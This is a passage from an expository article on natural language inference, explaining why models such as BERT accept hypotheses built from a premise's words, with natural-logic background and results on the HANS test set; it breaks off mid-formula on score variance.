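# Word overlap and false entailment: why language models accept hypotheses built from the premise's words, and what training against the error has achieved

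## When a hypothesis built from the premise's words follows from it

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. "A crow is sitting on the roof" entails "A bird is sitting on the roof", because the second sentence must be true if the first one is. Computer scientists and linguists also call the task recognizing textual entailment, and they use it to measure how well a program handles meaning. The program answers only with a label, so it does not need to write well or search a database, but it should need to understand both sentences.

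A subset hypothesis is one whose words all occur in the premise. For example, "Tourists helped the lawyer" is a subset hypothesis for the premise "Angry tourists helped the lawyer". Subset hypotheses usually follow from their premises, so a program that only compares the two lists of words will label most of them correctly. But it will also accept "The lawyer helped tourists", which does not follow. Language models (neural networks trained on large amounts of text) are prone to this error when they learn NLI from the standard datasets. Whether a subset hypothesis follows depends on word order and on small words such as "if", "no" and "probably", and linguists can state fairly precisely how.

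### Labels and datasets

Most NLI datasets have three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. A premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is true, and contradicts it if the hypothesis must be false whenever the premise is true. Every other pair is neutral. For example, the premise "The cat is on the mat" is neutral with the hypothesis "The cat is sleeping", because a cat on a mat may be asleep or awake. A coarser version of the task merges neutral and contradiction into one label, non-entailment.

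Neural networks need many labeled pairs to learn from, and two collections supply most of them. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced one of these, the Stanford corpus, SNLI, with 570,152 pairs. About 2,500 paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk saw photo captions without the photos. For each caption, a worker wrote three new ones: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".

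Captions describe visible scenes and rarely touch on belief, possibility or time. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) repeated the procedure with premises from ten kinds of English, including fiction, government documents, travel guides and telephone conversations, to cover more of the language. The resulting Multi-Genre corpus, MNLI, has about 433,000 pairs, of which 392,702 are for training. Its premises average 22.3 words, against 14.1 in SNLI. The wording of the task stayed close to SNLI's. Workers wrote one sentence that was "definitely correct" about the situation or event in the premise, one that "might be correct" and one that was "definitely incorrect".

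In both projects, other workers then relabeled a sample of the pairs. Each checked pair had five labels, including its author's, and a label with at least three votes became the official one. All five labels agreed for only about 58 percent of the checked pairs in each corpus.

### How a pretrained model learns the task

Much of the research on word overlap uses BERT, a model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained in two stages. The first stage, pretraining, needs no NLI labels and uses 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. During pretraining, 15 percent of the word pieces are hidden, and the network learns to predict them from the text on both sides. It also learns to judge whether one passage directly followed another in the source.

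The second stage is fine-tuning. The researcher takes the pretrained network, adds a small output layer and continues training on labeled pairs. For NLI the steps are these:

1. The premise and the hypothesis enter the network as one sequence, with a special classification marker in front and a separator between them. Each token also carries a learned vector that shows which sentence it belongs to.
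2. The network's layers combine information across the whole sequence, so that the words of each sentence can affect the representation of the other.
3. The final vector at the position of the classification marker, C, stands for the pair as a whole. In the smaller version of BERT it has 768 numbers.
4. A new matrix W, with one row of 768 weights per label, turns C into three scores, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: softmax(CWᵀ).
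5. Training changes the weights so as to lower the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label.

The matrix adds only 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights, but fine-tuning adjusts all of the network's roughly 110 million weights. Devlin's group made three passes over the training data, in batches of 32 pairs. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes a variant that adds two layers instead of one but is essentially the same.

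A second model, RoBERTa, shares BERT's architecture. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) repeated the pretraining with different settings and more data, and concluded that BERT had received far too little training. According to *Medical Concept Normalization in a Low-Resource Setting* (2024), RoBERTa was pretrained on 160 gigabytes of text, more than ten times as much as BERT, with a new choice of hidden words on each pass and without the task of judging whether passages belong together. Both models are fine-tuned in the same way. The loss falls whenever the model gives the correct label a higher probability, whichever property of the pair it relies on. If shared words are enough to predict the label, training will reinforce attention to shared words.

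### Three rules, one inside another

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) defines three rules that a model could follow instead of doing real inference. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the premise is a string of words p₁ p₂ … pₙ and the hypothesis is a string h₁ h₂ … hₘ.

- The **lexical overlap heuristic** is the rule that the premise entails the hypothesis whenever {h₁, …, hₘ} ⊆ {p₁, …, pₙ}, that is, whenever each word of the hypothesis occurs somewhere in the premise. Order is irrelevant.
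- The **subsequence heuristic** is the rule that the premise entails the hypothesis whenever the hypothesis is an unbroken run of the premise, pᵢ pᵢ₊₁ … pⱼ.
- The **constituent heuristic** is the rule that the premise entails the hypothesis whenever some node in the premise's parse tree covers exactly the words of the hypothesis. A parse tree is the diagram that groups a sentence into phrases and clauses.

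A subsequence here is an unbroken run of words from the premise, although in mathematics a subsequence can skip elements. *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference* (McCoy and Linzen, 2018), which proposed the subsequence rule, gives the example of "John likes Baltimore", a subsequence of "John likes Baltimore a lot". "The actors saw the author" is not a subsequence of "The actors that danced saw the author" because it skips "that danced", so only the lexical overlap rule covers that pair.

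The rules are nested. The words under one node of a parse tree stand next to each other, so every constituent is an unbroken run of words, and every unbroken run consists of words from the premise. However, not every unbroken run is a constituent, and a hypothesis can use the premise's words without keeping them in an unbroken run. The table shows examples from McCoy and colleagues. Each arrow marks a proposed inference, and all three inferences are wrong.

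| Proposed inference | All words in the premise | Unbroken run | Complete phrase or clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | yes | no | no |
| The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | yes | yes | no |
| If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | yes | yes | yes |

In "The doctor near the actor danced", "the actor" belongs with "near", and "danced" belongs with the whole phrase "the doctor near the actor". The words "the actor danced" are adjacent, but no node of the parse tree covers only them. "The artist slept", by contrast, is a complete clause introduced by "if".

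A wrong inference about a constituent counts against all three rules. A wrong inference about the paid doctor counts only against lexical overlap, because a model that accepted only unbroken runs of the premise's words would reject it. HANS, the test set that McCoy's group built from such constructions, therefore keeps the types separate by excluding unbroken runs from its lexical overlap hypotheses and constituents from its subsequence hypotheses.

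### Why the rules are so often right

People mostly shorten a sentence by leaving things out, which usually makes its claim weaker and therefore more likely to be true. The theory of natural logic explains when the shorter sentence follows from the longer one. It derives conclusions by editing ordinary sentences, without translating them into formal notation. MacCartney and Manning (2007) implemented it as a computer program in *Natural Logic for Textual Inference*.

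The theory starts from a relation of containment between expressions, x ⊑ y. For nouns it means that everything x applies to is also something y applies to: penguin ⊑ bird. For verb phrases, eat quickly ⊑ eat. For whole sentences, ⊑ is simply entailment. An expression f that takes others as its arguments can then treat containment in three ways:

- f is **upward-monotone** if x ⊑ y guarantees f(x) ⊑ f(y). A more general term may replace a more specific one.
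- f is **downward-monotone** if x ⊑ y guarantees f(y) ⊑ f(x). A more specific term may replace a more general one.
- f is **non-monotone** if neither guarantee holds.

Most expressions of English are upward-monotone, and deleting a modifier nearly always leaves a more general term, so most deletions produce a sentence that follows from the original. For example, "Some young lawyers danced" entails "Some lawyers danced". MacCartney and Manning's *An extended model of natural logic* gives a procedure for checking any particular deletion.

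1. Identify the edit. It is a single deletion, of "young".
2. Find the relation between the phrase before and after the edit, apart from its context. Every young lawyer is a lawyer, so young lawyers ⊑ lawyers.
3. Carry that relation up through the sentence. "Some" is upward-monotone in the noun phrase it governs, so the direction stays the same: some young lawyers danced ⊑ some lawyers danced.
4. Join the results of all the edits. There was only one, so the premise entails "Some lawyers danced".

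The same edit turns "No young lawyers danced" into "No lawyers danced", and young lawyers ⊑ lawyers still holds. But "no" is downward-monotone, so the direction flips at step 3, giving no lawyers danced ⊑ no young lawyers danced. The hypothesis entails the premise, but not the other way round. If one elderly lawyer danced and no young ones did, the premise is true and the hypothesis is false. The correct label is neutral, although the hypothesis again consists entirely of words from the premise.

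"Every" reverses the direction of entailment only for its noun. "Every young lawyer danced" does not entail "Every lawyer danced", but "Every lawyer danced slowly" does. Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) list how the common determiners behave in *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?*, and their list translates directly into rules for deleting words.

| Determiner | Deleting a modifier of its noun | Deleting a modifier in the rest of the sentence |
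|---|---|---|
| some, a, several, many | safe | safe |
| every, each, all | unsafe | safe |
| no, few, at most five | unsafe | unsafe |
| the, both, most | no guarantee | safe |
| exactly five | no guarantee | no guarantee |

Other words besides determiners also reverse the direction of entailment. Yanaka and colleagues list negations ("not", "never"), verbs such as "deny" and "avoid", nouns such as "lack of", adverbs such as "hardly", the preposition "without", and conditional words such as "if" and "unless". Two reversals cancel out, so the presence of one of these words does not show that a deletion breaks the entailment. For example, "Nobody can enter without a valid passport" entails "Nobody can enter without a passport". A valid passport is a passport, "without" reverses the direction of that entailment, and "nobody" reverses it again. A reader therefore needs the structure of the sentence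 to work out which of these words govern the deleted word.

The row for "the" matters because most of the sentences in HANS start with that word. McCoy's group counts "The banker near the judge saw the actor" as entailing "The banker saw the actor". If there are two bankers, one near the judge and one across the room, the shorter sentence doesn't specify which one it means, and a strict logician would not accept the inference. The inference holds if the reader takes "the banker" to be the same person in both sentences. NLI annotators routinely make this assumption, and the labels of many pairs depend on it. Bowman and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which "A tourist visited New York" entails "A tourist visited the city" only if the city is New York.

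Dropping one half of a conjunction works like dropping a modifier. "The artist and the student called the judge" entails "The student called the judge" because the longer sentence makes the stronger claim. Under negation, the longer sentence can make the weaker claim. Yanaka and colleagues include the premise "You don't like love stories and sad endings" with the hypothesis "You don't like love stories", labeled as non-entailment. Someone who enjoys love stories might still dislike the two together.

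Some modifiers break the default in any context, because they do more than narrow down the noun. A fake vaccine is not a vaccine, a former student is no longer a student, and an alleged spy may or may not be a spy. Deleting "not" is the extreme case, because it turns a sentence into its denial. "I don't care" and "I care" share nearly all their words but contradict each other. Dropping a verb's object can also break the entailment. "The author read the book" entails "The author read", but an MNLI premise about Enron executives who "were free to exercise their stock options" does not entail that they "were free to exercise", because "exercise" without an object suggests physical exercise.

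These exceptions are uncommon, and engineers relied on the default long before neural networks could learn it from data. According to MacCartney and Manning, most entailment systems of the 2000s penalized a hypothesis for adding material but not for dropping material. *NeuralLog* (2021), a more careful successor, first marks each word of the parsed sentence for direction, then deletes modifiers where the direction is upward and inserts them where it is downward.

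The default is right even more often in crowdsourced data than logic alone would lead one to expect. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, compared the words of each SNLI hypothesis with those of its premise, ignoring order. The premise contained all the hypothesis's words for 8.8 percent of the entailed hypotheses but only 0.2 percent of the neutral and contradicting ones. Since the three labels are about equally common in SNLI, these figures imply that about 96 percent of the hypotheses whose words all appear in the premise follow from it. Such pairs are a small part of both SNLI and MNLI, though. Williams and colleagues found that 2.5 percent of SNLI hypotheses and 0.9 percent of MNLI hypotheses differ from their premises by deletion alone.

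### Small changes that break the inference

Words other than "no" and "every" can also determine whether a subset inference holds. The table lists seven changes, each with an inference that holds and a nearly identical one that fails. Most of the pairs follow sentence patterns from McCoy and colleagues, with the nouns held constant to make the effect of each change easy to see.

| Change | Follows | Does not follow |
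|---|---|---|
| because / unless | Because the banker ran, the doctor left → The banker ran | Unless the banker ran, the doctor left → The banker ran |
| and / or | The lawyer danced, and the judge resigned → The judge resigned | The lawyer danced, or the judge resigned → The judge resigned |
| knew / said | The lawyer knew that the judge shouted → The judge shouted | The lawyer said that the judge shouted → The judge shouted |
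| certainly / probably | Certainly the artist saw the author → The artist saw the author | Probably the artist saw the author → The artist saw the author |
| passive turned into active | The senator was advised by the manager → The manager advised the senator | The senator was advised by the manager → The senator advised the manager |
| subject and object swapped | The senator met the artist → The artist met the senator | The senator mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senator |
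| real or apparent object | The manager heard the secretary who resigned → The manager heard the secretary | The manager heard the secretary resigned → The manager heard the secretary |

In examples built on "because", "and", "knew", "certainly" and contrasting words such as "if" and "or", the hypothesis is a whole clause of the premise, so the constituent heuristic accepts it. Whether it follows depends on whether the speaker is committed to that clause being true. "Because" and "although" commit the speaker to both clauses. "If" and "unless" commit the speaker to neither, so "Unless the banker ran, the doctor left" does not establish that the doctor left. "Or" commits the speaker only to at least one of the clauses being true.

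Verbs that introduce a clause fall into similar classes. MacCartney and Manning sort them by what they imply about the clause when the verb is affirmed and when it is negated. "He admitted that he knew" implies that he knew, and so does "He didn't admit that he knew". "He pretended he was sick" implies that he was not sick. "He wanted to fly" does not imply either that he flew or that he didn't. "Knew" behaves like "admitted", while "said" and "believed" do not imply that the clause is true or that it is false. MacCartney and Manning concede that their model does not fully capture the "admitted" class, because the speaker presupposes that the clause is true, and presuppositions survive negation in a way that ordinary entailments do not. In real text, these clauses can be deeply embedded. One MNLI premise describes a woman's chagrin at a magazine column "arguing that liberal education reform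 has been an unmitigated failure", and the hypothesis states the columnist's opinion as fact.

The pair with "probably" counts as non-entailment only under a strict standard, such as the one Yanaka and colleagues gave their annotators, in which an entailed hypothesis is true in any situation that the premise describes. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) uses a looser standard in its prompt, where entailment means that the hypothesis is "most likely true given the premise". Taken literally, that wording makes "The artist saw the author" follow from "The artist probably saw the author". The SNLI and MNLI instructions support the strict label, since they use the word "definitely". But because the standard varies, a wrong answer on "probably" is weaker evidence of a shortcut than a wrong answer on "unless".

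Passives and swaps concern who did what to whom, which English expresses mainly through word order. Only the lexical overlap heuristic predicts entailment for these hypotheses. The logic of deletion helps little with them, because deleting "was" and "by" from "The senator was advised by the manager" leaves "The senator advised the manager", which reverses the roles. MacCartney and Manning nevertheless class auxiliaries and prepositions as usually negligible for inference, and their program had no edit for moving a phrase. When the subject and object are swapped, the hypothesis follows if the verb is symmetric, like "met", but not with most other verbs. Swaps also fail with some nouns. One MNLI premise reads "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency", and its hypothesis makes accuracy a subcategory of consistency.

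In sentences such as "The manager heard the secretary resigned", neighboring words look like a unit but are not one. "Heard" can take a noun phrase as its object (one hears a person) or a clause (one hears that something happened). Here it takes the clause "the secretary resigned", so the manager may never have heard the secretary's voice. "Alice believes Mary is lying" has the same structure, and the false conclusion "Alice believes Mary" is nearly the opposite of what Alice thinks. McCoy and Linzen add two other constructions. In "The book on the table is blue", the words "the table is blue" are adjacent but do not form a unit, because "is blue" describes the book. In "The student sent the gift by Max yawned", the student received the gift and did not send it.

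People also misread such sentences. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic". When asked whether Jerry had played the violin, some answered yes. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from the sentences themselves.

### Neutral or contradiction?

"The actor was helped by the judge" clearly does not entail "The actor helped the judge", but it is harder to decide whether the pair should be labeled neutral or contradiction.

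The argument for neutral is that help can go both ways. Linguists check for entailment with the cancellation test, which *Quantum NLP models on Natural Language Inference* (2025) illustrates with "Mary ate an apple but did not eat any fruit". Speakers find that sentence contradictory, so eating an apple entails eating fruit. To test for contradiction, one joins the premise to the hypothesis itself, instead of its negation, and checks whether the result is contradictory. "The actor was helped by the judge, and the actor helped the judge in return" is an ordinary thing to say, so the premise does not rule out the hypothesis.

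McCoy and colleagues observe, however, that the premise does suggest that the actor gave no help, and that NLI annotators work with a loose notion of contradiction, which this suggestion may satisfy. The label also depends on whether the two sentences describe one event. Bowman and colleagues give the example of a boat that sank in the Pacific Ocean and a boat that sank in the Atlantic Ocean. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, and are neutral otherwise. Likewise, if the sentences about the judge and the actor describe a single act of helping, the judge was the helper and the actor was not. Bowman and colleagues asked workers to describe one photo so that such pairs would be treated as describing a single event. Applying that assumption to every pair of sentences would give absurd results, because a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment would then contradict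 a sentence about somebody's lunch.

Under the strict definition, neutral is the better label, because a true contradiction would remain if the speaker added "in return". But an annotator who follows the MNLI instructions, which ask about "the situation or event" in the premise, has a defensible reason to choose contradiction. The verb also matters. People often return help but seldom return a payment, so "The doctor was paid by the actor" makes "The doctor paid the actor" much less likely than the corresponding claim about helping. If contradiction is defined as "most likely false", two pairs with identical grammar could therefore get different labels.

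Annotators have trouble with the neutral label in general. In SNLI, agreement was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) calls neutrality a heterogeneous and contested category and points to the same weakness in several datasets.

McCoy's group avoided the problem by giving HANS only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and counting a model's answer of "neutral" or "contradiction" as non-entailment. This works for the actor and the judge, where the premise doesn't entail the hypothesis on any reading, but it doesn't help with "probably", where the disagreement is between entailment and neutral.

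## How often models accept subset hypotheses that do not follow

On an ordinary NLI test set, a model that relies on word overlap gives mostly the same answers as one that uses the meaning of both sentences. To tell them apart, researchers need counterexamples, which are pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise but does not follow from it. SNLI and MNLI contain few of these, so in 2018 several groups began generating test pairs by program, with each group covering one or two constructions. In 2019 McCoy's group included fifteen kinds of counterexample in HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems).

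### The tests of 2018

*Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* (Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues, 2018) tested InferSent on 14,670 generated pairs of comparative sentences. In half of them the hypothesis repeats the premise. In the other half the two nouns are swapped, so that "The man is more cheerful than the woman" is paired with "The woman is more cheerful than the man", which contradicts it using exactly the same words. InferSent is a recurrent network (one that reads a sentence word by word) that turns each sentence into a list of numbers and then compares the two lists. After training on SNLI, it labeled 84.8 percent of SNLI's test pairs correctly but only 50.4 percent of the comparatives, because it called most of them entailments whether or not the nouns were swapped. The follow-up paper, *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019), says it did so for "almost all"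 of the pairs and calls the pattern an overlap heuristic.

High word overlap did not always lead InferSent to predict entailment, though. Dasgupta's group also wrote hypotheses with one new word, either "less" in place of "more" or an added "not". InferSent tended to label these as contradictions, again largely regardless of word order, so it tended to reject "The man is less cheerful than the woman" even though the premise entails it.

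Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, studied the problem by reducing overlap. They first sorted 100 of a leading model's MNLI errors by hand and attributed 29 percent to word overlap, more than to any other cause. In these cases, high overlap had produced a wrong "entailment" or low overlap a wrong "neutral". They then added "and true is true" to the end of every hypothesis in MNLI's development set. The addition cannot change the correct label, and people who saw a sample of the altered pairs agreed with the original label 91 percent of the time. All six models they tested lost accuracy, and the best fell from 74.2 to 47.2 percent. In five of the six, wrong "neutral" answers rose from 33–39 percent of all errors to 74–86 percent.

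So when overlap drops, these models stop answering "entailment". This is good evidence that they use overlap, but the altered pairs are not counterexamples, and such an odd phrase might also disturb a model in other ways. Another of Naik's tests, which is closer to a counterexample, replaces one word of a sentence with its opposite, so that "I love the Cinderella story" becomes "I hate the Cinderella story". The correct label is always contradiction, but the six models chose it in only 6 to 36 percent of cases, and about 86 percent of their errors were "entailment". They did better on opposites that appeared in contradictions in their training data, which may be why InferSent handled the common pair "more" and "less".

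Kim, Malon and Kadav (2018), in *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction*, used a program to put SNLI hypotheses that follow from their premises into the passive and swap subject and object. "A woman is using a large umbrella" became "A woman is being used by a large umbrella". These reversed hypotheses are not strictly subset hypotheses, because the SNLI workers who wrote the originals could use words that are not in the premise, but they share about as many words with the premise as the originals do. Three models trained on SNLI got 81 to 84 percent of the ordinary passives right, but only 1, 1 and 5 percent of the reversed ones.

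Many of the reversed sentences are absurd, and a model could in principle reject them without using the premise. Kim's group tested this with a model given only the hypothesis. After training on data that included such sentences, it correctly identified 96 percent of them. The absurdity should have made the test easier, but the three full models still failed it. To get more plausible reversals, the group swapped people's names in claims from FEVER, a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia. For example, "Lois Lane's name was taken from Lola Lane's name" became "Lola Lane's name was taken from Lois Lane's name". The hypothesis-only model got 16 percent of these right, and the three full models, trained on FEVER, got 0 to 4 percent. This test has only 69 pairs. Also, one of the three models ignores word order by design, so it can reject a reversed claim only if it also rejects the original.

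A model might fail such tests because its training data lacked the construction. McCoy and Linzen guarded against that by building their pairs from phrases in MNLI. For example, their program combined "believed the story" and "the story was awful", which came from separate places in MNLI, into the premise "The Knights believed the story was awful", with the hypothesis "The Knights believed the story". They generated 200 such pairs using the verbs "heard", "believed", "felt" and "claimed", showed each to three crowdworkers, and kept the 88 that two of the workers found sensible and not entailed. Five recurrent networks with different pretraining scored 61 to 75 percent on MNLI but only 3 to 24 percent on the 88 pairs.

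Most of the few correct answers came from premises with a negation word that the hypothesis lacked, such as "They heard the tapes are of no importance". The "no" has nothing to do with whether anybody heard the tapes. When McCoy and Linzen removed the negation words, accuracy fell to between 0 and 3 percent. The network that had scored 24 percent dropped to 3, because it had been relying on the negation words to reject hypotheses.

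### The construction of HANS

HANS extends this approach to all three heuristics. For each one, McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates, five for hypotheses that follow and five for counterexamples, and generated 1,000 pairs from every template. That makes 30,000 pairs, half of them entailed. One of the subsequence templates is

The N₁ P the N₂ V → The N₂ V

where N stands for a noun, P for a preposition and V for a verb. It produces the premise "The lawyer by the actor ran" with the hypothesis "The actor ran", which does not follow.

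The vocabulary keeps the hypotheses plausible. It consists mainly of words for people (doctors, judges, tourists) and for things people do to each other, so any noun can go with any verb. No pair turns "The student read the book" into "The book read the student", because that hypothesis could be rejected as absurd without reading the premise.

McCoy's group also used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in each of the relevant patterns. To recognize that "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", a model must have learned that "believed" can introduce a clause. It would be unfair to expect this of a model trained only on sentences like "I believed the man".

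The group also excluded from each set any pair that falls under a narrower heuristic. To turn a model's three scores into one of HANS's two labels, the group used only the highest-scoring label. Adding the scores for "neutral" and "contradiction" instead made little difference, since the models nearly always assigned more than half the probability to a single label.

### Four models on HANS

McCoy's group trained four models on MNLI, choosing them because they process sentences differently. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) matches words between the two sentences without information about their order. ESIM is a recurrent network that processes words in sequence. SPINN receives a parse tree along with each sentence and combines words into phrases according to the tree. The fourth model is BERT. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model labeled correctly.

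| Model | MNLI test set | Follows: lexical overlap | Follows: subsequence | Follows: constituent | Does not follow: lexical overlap | Does not follow: subsequence | Does not follow: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

All four models accept nearly all the hypotheses. None correctly rejects more than 16 percent of any group of counterexamples, while random guessing would reject 50 percent. DA has no information about word order, so it could hardly have rejected hypotheses that only swap the premise's words. ESIM does have that information but accepts most of them too.

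SPINN has the best score on the subsequence counterexamples, and McCoy's group suggests that the parse tree helps, since a string like "the actor ran" is not a unit in it. The advantage is smaller when valid hypotheses are counted too. SPINN accepted 96 percent of the subsequence hypotheses that follow and 94 percent of those that do not, and for constituents 93 and 89 percent. Most of its lead over DA and ESIM comes from answering "entailment" less often in general, which also led it to reject some valid hypotheses. BERT separates the two kinds better. It accepted 95 percent of the valid lexical overlap hypotheses and 84 percent of the invalid ones, and for constituents 98 and 84 percent, though for subsequences the gap is only three points.

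BERT did better on the constituent set than on the subsequence set, even though every constituent is also an unbroken run of words and a model that accepted all unbroken runs would do equally badly on both. McCoy's group says that the sentences in the subsequence set may be harder, or that BERT may generally accept unbroken runs but make exceptions for certain cases. The scores for single constructions suggest that it does make exceptions.

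### BERT's results by construction

The next table breaks down BERT's score by the change that makes the inference fail. The last column gives its score on the most similar HANS pairs in which the hypothesis does follow, if there are any. For example, clauses under "if" or "unless" are compared with clauses under words like "because".

| What breaks the inference | Counterexample | Correct (%) | Correct on similar pairs that follow (%) |
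|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The judge called the lawyer → The lawyer called the judge | 0 | – |
| Passive turned into active, roles reversed | The senators were recommended by the managers → The senators recommended the managers | 0 | 100 |
| Two objects joined by "and" | The doctors advised the presidents and the tourists → The presidents advised the tourists | 39 | 77 |
| Noun taken from a prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager | 25 | 100 |
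| Noun taken from a relative clause | The actors advised the manager who the tourists saw → The manager advised the tourists | 18 | 99 |
| Clause mistaken for an object | The managers heard the secretary encouraged the author → The managers heard the secretary | 2 | – |
| Prepositional phrase after the subject | The managers near the scientist resigned → The scientist resigned | 6 | 100 |
| Relative clause after the subject | The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor → The senator saw the actor | 1 | 99 |
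| Participle mistaken for the main verb | The senators paid in the office danced → The senators paid in the office | 0 | – |
| Next clause's subject mistaken for an object | Before the actors presented the doctors arrived → The actors presented the doctors | 10 | – |
| Clause under "if" or "unless" | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor → The senators ran | 50 | 100 |
| Clause outside the "if" or "unless" | Unless the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced | 0 | 100 |
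| "Said that" | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker → The lawyer saw the banker | 22 | 99 |
| "Or" | The judges resigned, or the athletes mentioned the author → The athletes mentioned the author | 1 | 100 |
| "Probably" | Probably the artists saw the authors → The artists saw the authors | 8 | 100 |

The lexical overlap heuristic shows most clearly on swaps and passives, where BERT accepted all of the hypotheses. Its score of 0 percent on swaps was partly due to chance. When McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT 100 times for *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), scores ranged from 0 to 66 percent on swaps but never exceeded 4 percent on passives.

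For objects joined by "and", BERT rejected 39 percent of the invalid hypotheses, but it also rejected 23 percent of the valid ones, which is why its score on those is 77 percent. Much of the 39 percent therefore probably reflects a general tendency to reject hypotheses for these sentences.

The result for "if" and "unless" is more impressive. BERT rejected half of the clauses introduced by a conditional word, while it always accepted a clause introduced by a word like "because", so it had evidently learned something about conditional words. But neither clause of a conditional sentence follows from it, and BERT never rejected the other clause, such as "the lawyer danced" in "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced". BERT seems to have learned a narrower tendency to reject the clause right after the conditional word. The word "or" had almost no effect, even though it also stands directly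 before the clause in question.

"Said that" falls in between, at 22 percent. The low score for "probably" deserves less weight, because BERT's answer would be defensible under the looser standard of "most likely true." Leaving that template out raises BERT's average on the constituent counterexamples only from 16 to 18 percent.

### People on the same pairs

Several of the subsequence sentences in HANS come from psychologists' experiments on misreading, which raises the question of whether the test is too hard. McCoy's group tested a sample of it on Mechanical Turk crowdworkers, who averaged 76 percent, and on three linguists who did not know the project, who averaged 97 percent. An earlier study had found that the same crowdworking population scored 92 percent on MNLI, so HANS is harder for people as well.

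The crowdworkers made different errors from the models, though. They got 75 percent of the entailed pairs right and 77 percent of the non-entailed pairs. A reader relying on word overlap would be right on nearly all the entailed pairs and almost none of the non-entailed ones. BERT comes close to that pattern, averaging 97 percent and 12 percent. Because the crowdworkers did about equally well on both kinds of pair, McCoy's group concludes that the three heuristics are unlikely to have caused their errors.

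The 76 percent covers only workers who passed a screening. Each of the 200 participants judged 57 HANS pairs and ten control pairs, and the researchers discarded the 105 who got a control wrong. The discarded workers had spent 4.2 seconds on each pair, against 8.9 for those who stayed. The screening is unlikely to have removed people for relying on word overlap. In five controls the hypothesis repeated the premise, and in the other five it added a negation, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" followed by "The doctor did not see the lawyer". A worker who accepted subset hypotheses and rejected all others would have passed all ten, because "did", "not" and "see" do not occur in the premise. The screening would have removed workers who guessed or who gave every pair the same answer.

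However, the even spread is an average over all thirty templates, so particular constructions may still mislead people in the same direction as the models. Some readers did misunderstand the sentence about Jerry and the violin. The human results therefore rule out overlap as the general source of people's mistakes, but it could still cause some of them.

### From scores to heuristics

A score near zero on the counterexamples is more informative than a score near 50 percent. A model that couldn't understand the sentences and guessed would get about half of them right. A model that gets nearly all the counterexamples wrong and nearly all the entailed pairs right must be answering "entailment" almost every time. This is the pattern expected from the lexical overlap heuristic, since every hypothesis in HANS is a subset hypothesis.

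HANS alone cannot show that overlap causes the errors, because it contains no pairs with low overlap for comparison. Its sentences are also short and formulaic, and a model might label all sentences of that sort "entailment". *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021) suggests a related explanation for its own model's poor results on HANS. In the training data, sentences often have 20 or 30 tokens and share only one or two of them, while in HANS the sentences are shorter and share all but one or two. The paper limits this explanation to its own type of model, but input so unlike the training data could cause errors in other models too.

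Unfamiliar input would explain errors in general, but not why four differently built models all erred towards "entailment" when "neutral" was available. The same tendency appears outside HANS. When four added words lowered the overlap in ordinary MNLI pairs, the models that Naik's group tested moved from "entailment" to "neutral". In one pair from MNLI's own development set, the premise has a man leaving his mare Whitebelly behind and borrowing Gray Cloud, and the hypothesis swaps the two horses. All 100 of the BERT models that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned got it wrong.

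The most direct test is to change the overlap and see whether the model's answer changes. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) did this for several surface features in *UNMASK*. They point out that a feature can correlate with a label in the dataset without the model using it, and that even a higher error rate where the feature is present could have another cause. They had one language model rewrite MNLI pairs to remove the feature while preserving the relation between the sentences, and had another check the result. Then they measured whether the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. For BERT, it fell for nine of the ten features they tested, and for RoBERTa, it fell for six. The method recovered the known biases towards overlap and negation words. It doesn't perfectly isolate each feature, since a rewrite could remove several at once, but together with HANS it provides strong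 evidence that these models rely on overlap.

How precise the scores are is a separate matter. A thousand pairs from one template sound like a lot of evidence, but they are variations on a single sentence, and a model tends to get them right or wrong together. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, measured this effect. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a model labels pair i correctly and 0 if it does not, and let N be the number of pairs. The variance of the accuracy over repeated training runs then has two parts:

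Var(Acc) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σᵢ<ⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

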